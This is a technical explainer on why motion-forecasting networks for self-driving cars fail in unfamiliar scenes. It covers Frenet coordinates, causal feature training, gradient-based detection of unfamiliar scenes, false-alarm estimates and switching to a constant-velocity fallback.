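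A car driving around a roundabout with a radius of 20 metres at 8 m/s covers 24 metres of the circle in 3 seconds. A forecast that continues its initial velocity in a straight line is off by 13.8 metres at that point. In Frenet coordinates, the car moves 24 metres forward with no lateral offset, as it would on a straight street. A predictor that has never encountered a roundabout therefore still receives a familiar history, and its forecast follows the curve once it is converted back to road positions using the map.

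This requires an accurate map and the right choice of lane. Where a road forks, each branch has its own centreline, so the system has to predict the route or make a forecast for each branch. Pedestrians often don't follow a lane. The coordinates also remove the road's curvature from the history, which can hide useful information because drivers slow down for bends. Speeds change a little too. On the same roundabout, a car 2 metres inside the centreline travels at 8 m/s, but its $s$ increases by 8.9 metres per second.

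Hagenus and colleagues describe Frenet coordinates as a way to reduce differences between places. In a partial test of this idea, Demmler and colleagues gave QCNet Frenet positions, speeds and accelerations as extra inputs, along with other features such as speed limits and stop lines. With all of these features, the minFDE stayed at 0.69 metres. But they added the Frenet values to the usual coordinates instead of replacing them, and tested on data like the training data. Their result shows that the network didn't need this information in familiar places, but not whether changing coordinates would help in unfamiliar ones.

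### Separating causes from coincidences

A predictor may also fail in a new place because it relied on a coincidence in its training data. If parked cars line most of the straight streets in that data, it may use a row of parked cars to predict that the road continues straight. *CaDeT* tries to prevent this by dividing the network's internal features of a scene into causal ones, whose relation to the future should hold everywhere, and spurious ones, whose relation may change.

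During training, the method intervenes on the spurious features. It estimates how much the statistics of these features vary and uses this to imitate possible distribution shifts, which keeps the altered features realistic. A further training objective, based on variances, encourages the network to rely on features whose relation to the future survives the interventions. The general idea is easiest to follow in a simpler objective. If $L_i$ is the forecast error after intervention $i$, training could minimise

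$$\operatorname{mean}_i(L_i)+\lambda\operatorname{var}_i(L_i).$$

The second term penalises a network that depends on parked cars, because the network's error differs each time an intervention changes them. The error stays the same if the network uses the lane instead.

The method needs training data in which the correlated features sometimes appear separately. If every straight street had parked cars and no curved one did, a model couldn't learn from the data which of the two features matters. Interventions based on variation in the training data also can't imitate a kind of road that the data lack. Some correlations are worth keeping, since the positions of other vehicles can reveal a road's true course when the map is wrong. *CaDeT* reports better robustness to several kinds of shift on two large driving datasets.

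### Detecting an unfamiliar scene

None of these methods covers every scene, so a deployed system could also use a warning. The forecast error would be a natural warning sign, but the future is not yet known. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, use the history instead:

1. They split the history into an earlier and a later half, and stretch the earlier half to the length that the predictor's encoder expects.
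2. Without changing the encoder, they train a second decoder to forecast the later half. It outputs several Gaussian distributions, and its loss $\mathcal L$ is the negative log-likelihood of the true positions.
3. In operation, they compute how strongly this loss would change if the input $h$ to the decoder's last layer changed. The warning score is the size of that gradient, $\lVert\nabla_h\mathcal L\rVert$.

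The original predictor stays as it was, so its forecasts don't get worse. The score takes 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute.

A simplified case suggests why the gradient could work better than the loss itself. For one Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an error of $e$, the loss is $\log\sigma+e^2/2\sigma^2$ up to a constant, and its gradient with respect to the forecast position has size $e/\sigma^2$. At a busy junction with $\sigma=5$ and $e=5$ metres, the loss is 2.1 and the gradient is 0.2. On a quiet street with $\sigma=0.5$ and $e=1$, the loss is 1.3 and the gradient is 4. The gradient is therefore larger on the quiet street, where the decoder was confident and wrong, even though the loss is larger at the junction, which is hard to predict but familiar.

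De Vita and colleagues measure detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. On the Shifts dataset, where the unfamiliar scenes come from new cities or new weather, their method reached 71.0% and the best earlier method reached 56.8%. Using the loss instead of the gradient gave 51.0%.

The results on Argoverse are less reliable. The researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and reported AUROCs of 70% to 79% for detecting the removed type of scene. But the scores varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. The researchers attribute this to unstable training on the reduced data. If unfamiliar scenes can have either larger or smaller gradients, an operator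 needs labelled examples of the shift to know whether a high or a low score is the warning, and won't have them for an unforeseen shift.

In a driving simulator, the method was tested on recognising collisions one second before impact. It scored 99.9% for merging, 96.1% at an intersection and 95.8% at a roundabout, compared with 99.9%, 64.3% and 85.1% for a network that reconstructs the history. One second is a short warning, since even braking at 8 m/s² would slow a car by only 29 km/h.

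### What these scores mean for false alarms

The paper does not report false-alarm or missed-detection rates, which matter more to an operator than AUROC. They can be estimated by assuming that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread. With an AUROC of 71%, a threshold that raises false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes would detect only 19% of unfamiliar ones. Detecting 90% of unfamiliar scenes would raise false alarms in 69% of familiar ones. With an AUROC of 96%, a threshold that raises false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes would detect 80% of unfamiliar ones.

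This is worse when unfamiliar scenes are rare. If they make up 1% of scenes, only about one in 27 of the first detector's alarms would be correct at a 5% false-alarm rate. The simulator test avoids this problem because half of its 2,000 episodes end in a collision.

### Switching to a simpler predictor

A warning helps only if the system has a better alternative to use. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that switches between a neural network and the constant-velocity baseline. A second network, called a router, scores each candidate forecast rather than only the scene, and the system uses the forecast with the higher score $R$.

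The router trains alongside the predictor. For each training scene, the method compares both forecasts with the true path and labels the closer one as the winner. The router then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(R_{\text{winner}}-R_{\text{loser}}\big).$$

The paper calls $\sigma$ a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, but the loss would then be infinite whenever the router ranked a pair wrongly, so $\sigma$ is presumably the logistic function. Training the router and the predictor together gives the router examples of bad neural forecasts, because the predictor's early forecasts are often worse than constant velocity.

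Li and colleagues trained the predictor MTR on one of two datasets and tested it on the other. They also tried a simpler router, which switched to a constant-velocity prediction when the predictions of three copies of MTR differed too much. The table shows minADE in metres.

| Method | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 | 5.03 |
| Constant velocity alone | 3.27 | 6.57 |
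| Switch when three MTRs disagree | 4.19 | 6.15 |
| Learned router | 3.05 | 4.41 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The learned router outperformed both of its components in both directions. But on Argoverse it was only 7% better than always using constant velocity, and its errors were six to seven times those of MTR trained on the matching dataset. Disagreement between copies was a poor guide to when to switch, since switching at random in about three-quarters of cases would have given almost the same minADE in both directions.

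The error on Argoverse is also suspiciously large. The study's Wayformer, trained on Waymo, had a minFDE of 12.9 metres there. *RetroMotion* quotes 3.14 metres for a Waymo-trained Wayformer on Argoverse 2, a figure taken from the same evaluation framework that supplied the first study's Wayformer code. The two versions of Argoverse differ in their scenes, history length and prediction horizon, but differences in data conversion may well explain part of the gap. If so, the constant-velocity model would lose much of its apparent advantage.

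On familiar data, the router made forecasts slightly worse than MTR alone. Li and colleagues don't report how often it switched wrongly, but the cost of wrong switches is easy to estimate for a detector that triggers the baseline. Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar scenes, $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the detection rate. Let $e$ be the network's error and $b$ the baseline's, with subscripts $F$ for familiar and $U$ for unfamiliar scenes. Switching reduces the average error only if

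$$\pi\,\beta\,(e_U-b_U)>(1-\pi)\,\alpha\,(b_F-e_F).$$

For MTR trained on Waymo, the table gives $e_U-b_U=3.6$ metres and $b_F-e_F=5.8$ metres. With 5% false alarms, the detector with an AUROC of 71% would help only if at least 29% of scenes were unfamiliar, and the detector with an AUROC of 96% would help only if more than 9% were. This assumes that a scene's error doesn't affect its chance of an alarm. A detector that mainly catches the worst failures would do better.

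The fallback also has to suit the unfamiliar scene. Constant velocity is a bad choice in a roundabout, and in the earlier example its forecast was 13.8 metres off after 3 seconds. Following the lane at constant speed would work there if the map is correct. Li and colleagues suggest that rule-based forecasts using lanes and traffic rules could replace the simple baseline.

False alarms matter much less when the detector only selects recordings for later training. Wang and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system stores scenes it flags as unfamiliar and developers add them to the next training set. If 1% of all scenes are unfamiliar, nearly 4% of those collected by the weaker detector at a 5% false alarm rate would be unfamiliar, almost four times the share in a random sample.
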